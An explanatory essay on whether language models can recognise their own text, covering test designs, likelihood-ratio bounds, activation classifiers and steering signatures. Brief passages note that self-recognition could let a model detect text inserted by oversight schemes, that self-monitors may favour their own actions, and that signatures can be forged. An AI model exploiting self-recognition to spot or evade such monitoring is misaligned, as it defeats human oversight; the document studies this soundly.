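# Is recognising one's own text just a classification task? Self-attribution in language models and the limits of supervised learning

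## What is a model asked when it must say whether a text is its own?

Self-attribution is the task of judging whether one wrote a given text. Researchers test this in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They collect texts from several models, and often from people, then show them to one of the models and ask which texts it wrote. Many papers call the ability self-recognition. In such a test, the *answerer* is the model asked whether it wrote the text. The *generator* is whatever produced the text, which may be the same model, a different model or a person.

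*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-attribution" in a different sense, to mean a model's ability to report which piece of supplied information, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, its answer depended on. A model might report this accurately and still be unable to recognise its own texts, so the two abilities are separate subjects.

### Where the question comes from

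The idea comes from a test that the psychologist Gordon Gallup used in 1970 to find out whether chimpanzees recognise themselves in a mirror. As *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) describes the test, the experimenter records how the animal behaves when it sees its reflection, then puts a dot on its forehead and records its behaviour at the mirror again. A marked change in behaviour counts as self-recognition. The animal can see the dot only in the mirror, so if it reaches for its own forehead, it is treating the image as information about its own body.

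A language model has no body to mark with a dot, as Gallup's mirror test requires, so people have tried substitutes. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) proposed that the judge in a Turing test, the conversation in which a machine tries to pass for human, could act as a textual mirror. A preprint, *A Turing Test for Self-Awareness* (2024), proposed a test for any machine. The test in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, by Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, is closer to Gallup's. One model writes a story, a model (possibly the same one) alters part of it, and the original writer has to find the altered part.

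Researchers also have a more practical reason to study self-recognition. Developers now use language models to grade the output of language models, and a model sometimes grades its own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether such judges favour their own output because they recognise it. Davidson and colleagues add the case of two copies of one model acting as lawyers for opposite sides of a dispute. A copy that realised its opponent was the same model could use itself to simulate the other side. Some schemes for supervising an untrusted model insert text from a weaker model into its transcript. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, point out that a model that reliably recognised its own output could tell the inserted text from the rest.

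### Writing one token at a time

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) gives an example. After the words "The Sun is", a model might assign 0.45 to "shining", 0.30 to "bright", 0.15 to "hot" and 0.001 to "rises", with the remaining probability spread over all other tokens. To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, so the same request will usually produce a different text each time. At temperature 0 it always takes the most likely token.

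The rule also works on text that the model did not write. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the *likelihood* of a whole text *y* in response to a request *x*:

P(y₁ … y_T | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

If "shining" has probability 0.45 after "The Sun is", and "today" then has probability 0.2, the two words together have a likelihood of 0.09. The calculation uses only the words and the model, so it works the same way for a newspaper article as for the model's own output. The result contains no record of who wrote the text.

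An ordinary model's *weights*, the stored numbers that determine the probabilities, stay the same while people use it, so they keep no record of what it has written. What looks like memory during a conversation is the transcript, which the software feeds back in at every step. Without the transcript, the model has no record of having written anything. (Some products save notes and paste them into later conversations, but the model then reads about its past as it would read any other text.) Davidson and colleagues rely on this in an experiment where models write questions, answer them and later try to pick out their own answers. The experimenters clear the context between steps. *The Mirror Test*, a 2025 forum post, complains that this makes the task much harder than Gallup's mirror test, and likens each new conversation to waking from anaesthesia with no memory of earlier ones.

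The complaint is fair as a comparison with chimpanzees, who had days to get used to the mirror. In most of these tests, the model answers in a fresh conversation and cannot recall whether it wrote the text, so it can only judge whether the text is the sort of thing it would have written. A person who finds an unsigned essay from their schooldays and has forgotten writing it is in roughly the same position. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-recognition as a model's ability to recognise its own traces "without contextual memory".

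### The task as a supervised decision problem

Spam filtering is a textbook example of a *supervised decision problem*. Each input is an email with a correct label, "spam" or "not spam". A learning program uses many labelled emails to find a rule that maps an email to a label. The rule's score is the share of unseen emails it labels correctly. If *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label and *f* is the rule, the aim is to find an *f* for which f(x) = y as often as possible on unseen inputs.

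Self-attribution fits the same form. The input *x* is a text, usually together with the request that prompted it. The label *y* is 1 if the answerer generated the text and 0 if it did not. The rule *f* maps *x* to the answerer's verdict, and the score is the share of verdicts that match the labels.

St. Amand and colleagues built such a dataset from 250 requests in four public collections, covering summaries of how-to articles, open-ended chat, safety-related questions and programming tasks. They had every model in the study respond to each request. They know the correct label for each response because they know its *provenance*, the process that produced it, which here means the model they sampled it from. This makes the labels less like spam labels than they first appear, because a person who doubts a spam label can usually check it by reading the email, while an experimenter who doubts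 which of two similar models wrote a summary has to check the records.

In most tests, the model sees no labelled examples beforehand. It gets an instruction and a text, and the experimenters use labels only to score its answers. But they can also *fine-tune* the model, adjusting its weights so that it gives the correct answer on labelled examples, and then test it on examples they held back. Panickssery and colleagues did this with summaries of 500 news articles, and St. Amand and colleagues did it with sets that were half "self" and half "other". Self-attribution is then a supervised decision problem in the full sense, as spam filtering is.

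### Three ways to ask, and what guessing scores

In *paired presentation*, the answerer sees two responses to the same request and must pick the one it wrote. St. Amand and colleagues tell the answerer that one response is its own from another conversation and the other came from a different model, then ask, "Which response is your original output?" Models often favour whichever option comes first, or last, so experimenters show every pair in both orders. A model that always picks the first option then scores exactly 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

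Davidson and colleagues asked models to pick out their own answer from two, three or five options, where guessing would be right 50%, 33% and 20% of the time. To compare results across these settings, they assumed that a model gives each text a hidden score and picks the one with the highest. Scores for other models' texts come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score for the model's own text comes from the same distribution shifted by *X*, the strength of recognition. If *X* is 0, the model is guessing. With two options, the predicted accuracy is Φ(*X*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an *X* of 1 corresponds to about 76% correct. The same *X* predicts lower accuracy with five options, which lets the experimenters convert results on three or five options to the two-option scale.

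In *individual presentation*, the answerer sees one text and answers yes or no. This gives it less evidence than a pair, which, as St. Amand and colleagues observe, contains about twice as much text and lets the answerer compare the two. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that models able to tell their text apart in pairs tend to fail when they see one text alone. The score a model can get without recognising its own text also depends on how many of the texts are its own. If half are, guessing scores 50%. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) drew equal numbers of texts from ten models, so only a tenth were the answerer's own, and a model that always said "no" would score 90%. The ten models averaged 82.1% on texts of about 100 words, which is below that baseline.

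Some scoring rules prevent the proportion of a model's own texts in the test from affecting its score. St. Amand and colleagues compute accuracy separately on the model's own texts and on everyone else's, then give the two equal weight. Under this rule, a model that always says "yes", one that always says "no" and one that guesses at random all score 50%. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, instead use the probability the model assigns to the token "Yes", and count a success when that probability is higher after the model's own text than after the rival text. (This is Nina Panickssery; Arjun Panickssery led the study of model judges.) Chance is again 50%, but the two rules can disagree. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.10 after its own text and 0.05 after someone else's, it would answer "no"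 both times and score 50% under St. Amand and colleagues' rule. It would score 100% under Ackerman and Panickssery's rule, because it separates the texts even though it would claim neither. A percentage from an individual test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it.

In the remaining format, the question is about *turns within the current conversation*. A chat transcript contains role labels that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and developers train models to treat the text in assistant turns as their own words. An experimenter can therefore present a text as something the model has just said. St. Amand and colleagues put each candidate response in a separate assistant turn and then ask, in a user turn, which one the model originally wrote. Both candidates have the same role label, so the label doesn't help the model choose, and chance accuracy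 stays at 50%. They also test a version with a single response and a yes-or-no question, scored as before.

A forum post, *A Mirror Test for LLMs*, describes a game in which role labels don't show the model which text is its own. On each turn the model outputs one token. The transcript then displays that token next to one from another source, under the headings "Source 1" and "Source 2", both inside the assistant turn. The model has up to twenty turns and one guess as to which source it is, so a blind guess again succeeds half the time. Even within the conversation, the model has only what the transcript preserves. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 output "Kaleidoscope" and on the next turn saw "Cascade" and "Kaleidoscope" with nothing to show which was its own. It wrote in its reasoning that it had no memory of what it had output.

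When the transcript does preserve authorship, the task can be trivial. *The Mirror Test* pasted models' replies back to them as user messages and reported that several models identified the text as their own without prompting. Commenters objected that a four-line script could do the same by comparing two strings, since the original reply was still in the transcript. The author replied that nobody had trained the models to do this or asked them to. That may be true, but it concerns how the models acquired the behaviour, and string comparison is still enough to pass. The test also has no fixed chance level, so to interpret the result one would need to know how often the same models claim pasted text that they did not write.

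Role labels can also mislead. An experimenter can place another writer's text in the assistant's turn, a practice called *prefill*, or show a model its own earlier text as if someone else had sent it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), a study of models that monitor their own actions, independently varies whether the prompt implies that an action was the model's own and whether it really was.

### The dispute

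Suppose a model labels new texts "self" or "other" with 95% accuracy. On one view, it has recognised its own writing in the only sense a test can establish. Panickssery and colleagues similarly define self-recognition as the capability of distinguishing one's own outputs from those of others, and say they use "self" in a "prosaic" sense, without claiming that the model has any notion of itself. On the opposing view, high accuracy is not enough to show self-recognition. Ackerman and Panickssery separate "true" self-recognition, which draws on knowledge of one's own writing style, from "discriminability", the ability to detect that two sets of texts differ. A model could have the latter without knowing which set is its own. The correct label also depends on which model is answering, so the same text by Claude counts as "self" when Claude answers and as "other" when GPT-4 does. It depends on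 provenance too, and two identical texts can have different origins. On this view, a fixed list of texts with fixed labels cannot capture the task, however accurately a model learns to reproduce the list. No single author makes this whole argument, which is reconstructed here from points that several make separately.

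## How far does treating it as labelled classification get?

The strongest case for treating self-attribution as classification starts from a long-established statistical result about how well anyone can tell two sources apart. A model in a fresh conversation has no memory of writing the text, so it can only infer what kind of source produced it. Li and colleagues accordingly call self-recognition "amnesic authorship attribution grounded in distributional regularities". On this view, asking whether a model recognises its writing is like asking whether a wine taster can name the vineyard, because the right answer is already known and the response can be scored against it.

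### The best possible test

A judge has to say whether a text came from a fixed model, M, or a fixed alternative, Q. Q can be another model, a person or a mixture of sources. If the other texts come in equal numbers from nine models, for example, Q is the source that picks one of the nine at random to write each text. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to decide whether M or Q responds to a request, then shows the judge the response. Suppose the judge knows the probabilities M(y) and Q(y) that M and Q, respectively, would write the text *y* in response to that request. Which source should the judge name?

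Statisticians call M(y)/Q(y) the *likelihood ratio* of the text. The judge can wrongly credit M with a text that Q wrote, or miss a text that M wrote. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, for any limit on how often the judge may wrongly credit M, it misses the fewest of M's texts by answering "M" whenever the likelihood ratio is above some cut-off, though it may need to choose at random when the ratio is exactly at the cut-off. When M and Q write equally often and both mistakes are equally bad, the best cut-off is 1, so the judge names whichever source was more likely to produce the text.

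How often this rule gives the right answer depends on how much the two sources differ. The relevant measure is the *total variation distance*:

TV(M, Q) = ½ Σ |M(y) − Q(y)|

The sum runs over every possible text. The distance is 0 if M and Q give every text the same probability, and 1 if no text could have come from both. The best possible accuracy is

½ × (1 + TV(M, Q))

This is because, under the best rule, each text y adds half of the larger of M(y) and Q(y) to the judge's accuracy. The half comes from the coin toss. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the gap between them. Over all texts, the averages sum to 1 and the half-gaps sum to the total variation distance.

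Suppose M and Q differ only in how they open their replies, and the judge sees only the opening:

| Opening | Probability under M | Probability under Q | Likelihood ratio | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | M |
| "Sure" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | either |
| "Well" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Q |

The gaps are 0.4, 0 and 0.4, so the distance is half their sum, 0.4, and the best accuracy is 70%. A judge who answers "M" to "Certainly" and "Sure" and "Q" to "Well" achieves this, getting 90% of M's replies and 50% of Q's right. Because "Sure" is equally likely from M and Q, a judge who answered "Q" to it would also average 70%, with 60% of M's replies and 80% of Q's right. The choice between the two rules matters only if one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

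Nobody can beat 70% here. The limit applies to a classifier trained on a million labelled examples and to a human expert. It applies to M too, as long as M sees nothing but the opening. This is a real advantage of the classification view, because it gives the experimenter something better than 100% to compare a score with. If M scores 70% on this task, it has used all the evidence there was, and it would be odd to mark it down for the rest. (The numbers would of course change if a different model were answering, or if further training changed how M opens its replies.)

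The best rule also depends on what share of the texts M wrote. In the test by Bai and colleagues, the answerer wrote a tenth of the texts. If M wrote the same share of the replies in the example, the judge should answer "M" only when the likelihood ratio is above 9, but no opening has a ratio above 3. The best strategy is then to answer "Q" every time, which is right 90% of the time. So a model that had the exact probabilities, and aimed only to be right as often as possible, would never answer "M", and its answers would look exactly like those of a model with no self-recognition.

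### Why longer texts are easier

One opening is weak evidence, but several together are stronger. If the judge sees the openings of several replies, all from the same source and each chosen independently, the likelihood ratio for the whole set is the product of the separate ratios. One "Certainly" has a ratio of 3, so two have a ratio of 9. With two openings, the total variation distance rises from 0.4 to 0.56 and the best accuracy from 70% to 78%. With three, the best accuracy is 82.6%.

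Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes the trend easier to see. Each opening adds about 0.50 to the logarithm of the ratio on average when M is writing, and subtracts about 0.59 when Q is writing. Over *n* openings, the gap between the two averages grows in proportion to *n*, while the random variation around them grows only in proportion to the square root of *n*, so the two writers become easier to tell apart as the number of openings increases.

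A short calculation shows how fast the error falls. The best judge's error rate is half the sum, over all texts, of the smaller of M(y) and Q(y). The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product. For independent openings, this gives

error ≤ ½ × (Σ √(M(y) × Q(y)))ⁿ

where the sum now runs over the three openings. In the example the sum is about 0.87, so every extra opening cuts the bound by 13%. After fifty openings, the best judge is wrong less than once in 2,000 tries. M and Q are no more different in their habits than before, but the judge has seen far more of them.

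The tokens of an actual text aren't independent, however, so the calculation above no longer proves anything about the error, even though the ratio still builds up token by token.

### Attribution without training

*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* gives a proof that allows for this dependence. The method uses the *log-perplexity* of a text under a model, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to the text's tokens. Less predictable text has a higher log-perplexity. In the paper's illustration, after "The Sun", a model gives "dances" a probability of 0.005 and then "quietly" a probability of 0.007. The log-perplexity of these two words is about 5.1. For "also rises", with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.88, it is about 0.9.

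When all the candidate sources are known models, the test compares their log-perplexities on the text. With two candidates, it attributes the text to the one with the lower log-perplexity, meaning the one that assigns the text a higher probability. This is the likelihood-ratio test with a cut-off of 1. The paper also covers groups of models, such as those an employer has approved and those it has banned. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that an approved model wrote the text. The test rejects this if some banned model has a lower log-perplexity on the text than every approved model. A *Type I error* is attributing an approved model's text to a banned model, and a *Type II error* is failing to detect a text that a banned model wrote.

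The proof shows that the chance of either error falls exponentially as the text gets longer, provided the models differ by at least some minimum amount. The paper measures this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which a wrong candidate's surprise exceeds the true author's (0.50 per opening in the example above). When the minimum difference is small, halving it quadruples the text needed for the same guarantee. Telling apart two models from one family, built in similar ways from similar data, is therefore likely to require much longer texts than telling apart two unrelated models. If two models have identical probabilities, no test can separate them at any length. Adding candidates has a much smaller effect, since multiplying the number of banned models by ten adds only a fixed amount to the length required.

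In most self-attribution tests, though, the answerer doesn't know who else might have written the text. The paper also has a test for this situation, called "A or not A". The null hypothesis is that model A did *not* write the text, on the principle that a suspect is innocent until proven guilty. A Type I error is now wrongly naming A as the author, and a Type II error is failing to name A as the author of a text it wrote.

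Since the other source is unknown, nobody can compute its half of the likelihood ratio, so the test uses A's entropy instead. At each position in the text, it calculates the average negative log-probability the next token would have if A were writing. It averages these entropies over the text and compares the result with the log-perplexity, which is the average negative log-probability A gives to the tokens that actually appear. If A wrote the text, the two should nearly agree, so the test attributes the text to A if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, *t*. In the example of the openings, M's entropy is about 0.90 and its log-perplexity on Q's openings averages about 1.61, a gap that is easy to detect with enough text.

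Without Q, however, the test can misattribute another source's text to M. Imagine a third source that opens with "Certainly" 78.4% of the time, opens with "Well" 21.6% of the time and never uses "Sure". A judge who knew its habits could tell it from M over a long run of openings, because "Sure" would never appear. But its average surprise under M is also 0.90, so the "A or not A" test would keep attributing its text to M however much of it there was. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that the average surprise of any other source's text differs from A's expected surprise by at least some minimum amount. That may well hold for most real writers, and the paper reports that its experiments with human text are consistent with it. But the assumption covers everyone who is not A, and labelled examples can support it only for the writers they include.

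The guarantee is also loose. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.5, the paper's bound on missed texts falls below 5% only at about 115,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. This is a worst-case bound, however, and the paper reports strong performance on texts of practical length. The method also works for models whose interfaces don't reveal the probabilities, such as Anthropic's Claude, though estimating them requires sampling the next token many times at each position. In most settings, 1,000 samples per position gave nearly the same performance as exact probabilities.

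All this supports the classification view, at least as an account of what the text contains. If two sources differ consistently, even slightly, a long text contains enough evidence to tell them apart, and the method for doing so is known. Anyone who has the probabilities can use it, not just the model in question.

### Reading the model's internal states

Before a model computes its probabilities, it processes each token through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) asked in *LLM Self-Recognition* whether activations reveal authorship better than the probabilities do.

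They took 8,192 BBC news articles with human-written summaries and had four small models summarise the same articles in one or two sentences. This makes the task harder than with free writing, because a short summary has to cover the main facts and leaves little room for style. They then ran each summary back through the model, averaged the activations from one layer over the whole text, and trained a linear classifier on 80% of the examples, keeping the rest for testing.

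For comparison, they scored each summary by its *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, expecting the model's own summaries to score lower than the human ones. They ran both methods with the original request included and again with the summary alone. Each score below is the percent chance that a method ranks a random summary by the model above a random human one, so guessing would score 50.

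| Method | Ministral-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, with request | 100 | 99.99 | 99.96 | 99.82 |
| Perplexity, with request | 99.71 | 99.19 | 99.43 | 97.07 |
| Classifier, summary alone | 99.99 | 99.16 | 99.03 | 98.58 |
| Perplexity, summary alone | 32.33 | 47.86 | 47.49 | 52.27 |

With the request included, the methods perform about the same. Without it, the classifier does almost as well as before, but perplexity becomes useless for the Llama models. For Ministral, perplexity scores 32, which means that the human summary was usually the less surprising of the two, so a judge would do better by reversing the rule. Ardoin and colleagues suggest that Ministral may have seen some of the BBC material in training.

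That may be right, but the theory already gives reasons to expect trouble. A perplexity threshold uses only M's half of the likelihood ratio, and low perplexity under M is not by itself evidence that M wrote the text. Replies from a source that always opened with "Certainly" would have lower perplexity under M than M's own replies do. The perplexity calculation also omits the request. The model wrote its summary given the article, and the probability of a summary given the article can be very different from its probability given nothing. For example, a sentence full of names and figures from the article is much easier to predict with the article than without it. The inverted result is therefore not a counterexample to Neyman and Pearson, because the perplexity method leaves out most of what their test requires.

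It is less clear how far the classifiers' near-perfect scores are evidence of *self*-recognition. Each classifier had to separate one model's summaries from summaries written by people. A classifier that had learned to spot machine-written summaries in general, or the BBC's house style, would do just as well. Ardoin and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one area of news worked well on others, so it probably wasn't relying on subject matter. But all the human summaries came from the BBC, and the test contained no summaries by other models, so changing the label from "self" to "machine" would not have changed the scores.

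Ardoin and colleagues' other experiment comes closer to the question of which model wrote a text. Two copies of the same model have a total variation distance of 0, so nobody can tell their texts apart. To make them distinguishable, they gave each copy its own signature. They drew a random list of numbers, set 99.7% of them to zero, and added the result to the activations of a middle layer every time the model produced a token. This is a form of *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Each random list slightly changes the model's word choices in a different way.

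To detect the signature, the researchers ran the finished text through the model and trained a small neural network to predict from the activations at each token which of two signatures was present. They then classified the whole text by a vote over the token predictions. The abstract reports accuracy of over 98% across several settings. The detailed results support this for the two larger models, which had F1 scores of 99 to 100 for whole texts on both collections tested. (F1 combines the share of attributions that are correct with the share of relevant texts found.) The smaller models scored lower, with Llama-3.2-3B at 95.5 on answers to questions and 88.3 on continuations of news stories, and Llama-3.2-1B at 85.3 and 83.8.

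The signature can be partly detected without any training. Ardoin and colleagues measured how closely the activations lined up with each of the two random lists. This classified 84.6% of texts correctly, compared with 99.1% for the trained network, so some of the original nudge survived being turned into words and back. After a separate program paraphrased the texts, accuracy fell to 77.8% without training and 89.3% with it. When a model with a different architecture had written the text, detection fell to chance.

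Steering shows how much can be achieved by treating attribution as an engineering problem. If two sources are too similar to separate, researchers can change one until they are distinguishable. But the signature identifies the list of numbers added to a copy of the model, and it is the researchers who know which list went with which copy. They never ask the model whether it wrote the text. Ardoin and colleagues also warn that an attacker who obtained the list could forge the signature.

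### When the classifier succeeds and the model does not

*From Implicit to Explicit* showed three models one text at a time and asked each model whether the text was its own. The models were Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1-8B and a version of Qwen3-8B trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, each with about eight billion parameters. The texts were answers to questions on subjects such as finance, medicine, law and psychology. Human experts and ChatGPT had already answered the questions, and the experimenters added answers from the models themselves.

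The models' average accuracies, calculated from the improvements the paper reports, were about 39%, 49% and 49%, no better than guessing on a balanced set. But their internal states contained the information they needed, because a logistic regression trained on those states separated a model's own texts from the others with over 90% accuracy. Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers: it multiplies each number in the internal state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The paper calls the gap between what such a classifier can find and the model's own answers *implicit self-recognition*.

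Accuracy hardly improved when Bai and colleagues told their models which candidates might have written the text. This information could have helped, because the likelihood ratio depends on Q as well as M, and a model shown a single text has to guess what Q might be. The result suggests that not knowing the possible sources explains little of the gap.

*From Implicit to Explicit* tries a more drastic remedy, which it calls cognitive surgery. The experimenters collect a model's internal states as it reads its own texts and texts by others. For each group, they find the 64 directions that best capture how the states vary, and these directions define a region. When the model reads a new text, they check which region its internal state fits better. Before the model answers, they push the state hard in the direction that makes it output the matching word, either the one for "self" or the one for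 "other".

In the paper's detailed results, average accuracy rose to 83% for Qwen, 66% for Llama and 88% for the DeepSeek version. The abstract gives 99%, 98% and 97%, apparently from a later version of the experiments. Regions built from a model's own texts and ChatGPT's also distinguished its texts from those of models not used to build them. These results give the classification view some support, since the signal is strong, simple and not specific to one comparison model. On this view, the models could already distinguish their own texts, but their answers didn't reflect it.

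But the answer comes from the experimenters' procedure, which compares the two regions to determine the answer, and the push then makes the model state it. If the labels were swapped, so that the region built from the model's own texts was named "other", the same push would just as reliably make the model disown its own writing and claim everyone else's. The model's internal states would be equally separable in both cases. The experimenters' record of who wrote what, which they used to name the regions, is what makes one set of answers right and the other wrong.

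Likewise, if the logistic regression finds a distinction in a model's internal states, that doesn't show that the model uses the distinction, let alone that it uses it to answer questions about itself. A model's answers about authorship can depend on an internal signal of this kind. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in the internal states of one Llama model that they could add or subtract to make the model claim or disclaim arbitrary texts. However, *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models use one mechanism to explicitly detect text inserted into their own turn and another to react to it implicitly. If that holds more widely, a strong implicit signal might contribute little to the model's stated answer.

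A classifier that succeeds where the model fails solves the problem of sorting the texts. An auditor who wants to know whether a particular model wrote a report can use the classifier and ignore the model's own answer. But someone who wants to know whether the model can recognise its own writing learns only that the model contains the means to do so.

The benchmark by Li and colleagues tests sorting and identity separately. They give a model the first 128 characters of a text, let it continue, and show it its continuation alongside the one a person wrote, labelled "Entity 1" and "Entity 2". In one task, the model has to say which entity it is. In the other, the pair serves as an example, and the model has to attribute a new pair of texts to the same entities. A model could do the second task perfectly by matching styles, without knowing which entity it was. Any classifier trained on labelled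 texts has this limitation, because it learns which texts belong together but someone else has to label one group "self".

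## Why does the right label depend on which model answers, and what does training do to it?

Whether the label "self" is right for a text depends on which model answers, whereas a spam email is spam whichever filter reads it. In the earlier example, M opens its replies with "Certainly", "Sure" and "Well" with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and Q does so with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. One of the best rules for M is to answer "mine" to "Certainly" and "Sure" and "not mine" to "Well", which is right 70% of the time. If Q applies the same rule to the same texts, it is right about half of its own replies and only a tenth of M's, which is 30% overall.

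The two scores add up to 100% because every text that is "self" for M is "other" for Q. Any rule that uses only the text must therefore average 50% across the two models. More training examples or longer texts would not raise this average, although longer texts make M and Q easier to tell apart.

The same thing happens with more models. In the ten-model test by Bai and colleagues, each of the 1,000 texts was "self" for one model and "other" for the remaining nine. Suppose all ten models applied the same rule, based only on the text, and it labelled 300 of the texts "self". Taken together, the models would recognise 30% of their own texts and correctly reject 70% of the texts by other models. If both kinds of text count equally, the score would be 50%, however many texts the rule labelled "self".

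One could argue from this that self-attribution is not a supervised decision problem, because each input in a supervised problem has one correct label, and these texts have no such label until we specify which model is answering. This form of the argument is a reconstruction.

Replacing the rule f(x), which takes only a text, with a rule g(a, x), which takes an answerer *a* and a text *x*, solves this problem. The correct label is 1 if *a* generated *x* and 0 otherwise. Bai and colleagues' other task avoids the problem by giving each model a list of the ten candidates and asking which of them wrote the text. The right answer is then the same for all ten models, so an ordinary dataset with ten labels is enough.

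I think this reply defeats the argument as stated. The label depends on two things, and the argument left one of them out.

### Does the model have to know which model it is?

In most self-attribution tests the question is "did you write this?", and the model has to work out for itself which model it is. *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, by the philosopher John Perry (1979), gives a reason to think that this is a different kind of knowledge. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to fix the sack only when he came to believe "*I* am making a mess". No description could replace the "I", because he would also have had to believe that the description fitted him.

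*Frege on Demonstratives* (Perry, 1977) gives an earlier example that is closer to the position of a language model. Rudolf Lingens, who has amnesia, is lost in a library and reads a biography of himself. However much he learns about Lingens, he does not know that he is Lingens. Suppose he also finds a box of letters. Even if the biography described Lingens's style well enough for him to pick out every letter Lingens wrote, he still could not say which letters were his own.

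The rejoinder can be applied to language models, though this is again a reconstruction. M might have complete information about M's habits and compute g(M, x) perfectly. But when someone asks whether it wrote a text, it must also select g(M, x), not g(Q, x), as its answer. Adding the answerer's identity as an input helps only if the model can determine which identity is its own.

The rejoinder is sometimes easy to answer. Developers often begin a conversation with instructions that include the model's name. A model that has read "You are M" only has to connect the "you" in the instructions with the "you" in the question, which takes ordinary reading comprehension.

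M can do well even without a name. Whenever researchers test M, the answerer is M, so the identity input never varies and can be built into a rule. For example, M could answer "yes" to "Certainly" and "Sure" without representing any fact about which model it is.

One rule works for both models without naming either: "Say yes if you would have opened this way with a probability of at least 0.3." M then says yes to "Certainly" and "Sure", while Q says yes to "Sure" and "Well". M scores 70% as before. Q now says yes to 80% of its own replies and no to 60% of M's, so it also scores 70%. The instruction is the same for both, but each model applies it to its own probabilities, much as the word "I" refers to whoever is speaking.

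The rejoinder is right that the correct label depends on which model is answering, and that no list of texts and labels captures this dependence. But the model doesn't need a belief about which model it is, because it can use the probabilities it assigns to the text.

Such a belief would matter if the model learned about its style from descriptions of it. Suppose M learns from an article that M overuses "Certainly". To use this when judging whether it wrote a text, it has to connect the M in the article with itself. One could test this by teaching one copy of a model an invented fact about the style of the model with its name, and teaching another copy the same fact about a different model. If only the first copy changed which texts it claimed as its own, that copy would have made the connection.

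Knowing its own name is not enough for a model to recognise its own text either. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, studied models with *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. They asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times and also tested whether it could pick its own summary from a pair. Most of the models lost a stable identity and gave dozens of different answers. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still mostly named itself or its developer correctly, but its self-recognition also fell to about chance. Its identity was also less secure than it looked, because its answers became unstable when the researchers told it to respond in the form of a Python string.

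### When training changes the writer

A language model uses the same weights to judge texts and to write them, so training it to recognise its own writing may also change how it writes. Training a spam filter, by contrast, does not change the emails it classifies.

Suppose that training shifts M's openings to 0.4 for "Certainly", 0.3 for "Sure" and 0.3 for "Well". The old rule now labels 70% of M's new replies and 50% of Q's correctly, for a score of 60%. No new rule could score higher, because training has made M more like Q, reducing the total variation distance between them from 0.4 to 0.2.

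A rule goes out of date only if the same evidence starts to favour the opposite label. If training moved M's openings to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, "Well" would become a sign of M. The old rule would then score 45%, which is worse than guessing, while the best rule would score 55%. The rule based on M's own probabilities would also reach 55% without retraining, because M would now claim "Sure" and "Well". But this rule is crude, because M's probabilities are only one of the two terms in the likelihood ratio. After the smaller shift, all three openings have a probability of at least 0.3, so M would claim everything and score 50%.

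Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of this kind of problem in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is *performative* if using it changes the thing it predicts. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, for example, and the higher rate makes default more likely. In ordinary supervised learning, the aim is to find the settings θ that give the smallest average loss, a penalty for mistakes, on data from a fixed source. In performative prediction, the source depends on the settings too. If D(θ) is the source of data once a rule with settings θ is in use, the quantity to minimise is

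PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z drawn from D(θ)

where ℓ(z; θ) is the loss on example *z*. Changing θ now changes both how the rule judges the examples and which examples it meets.

The obvious response is to retrain by repeatedly using the rule, collecting new data, and finding the best rule for that data. A rule is at a *stable point* if it is the best rule for the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. These terms from Perdomo and colleagues fit the example, although they were not writing about self-attribution. If training M on the old rule always leaves its openings at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the old rule remains the best one for the new replies, so it is stable with a score of 60%.

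A stable rule can still be a poor one. Suppose that training M to claim only "Certainly" would leave the probabilities of its openings at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. M would then recognise 70% of its own replies and reject 80% of Q's, for a score of 75%, and this rule would also be stable. Retraining could settle on either rule, depending on where it began. It might also never settle, if training on the old rule pushed M's probabilities past Q's and training on the opposite rule pushed them back.

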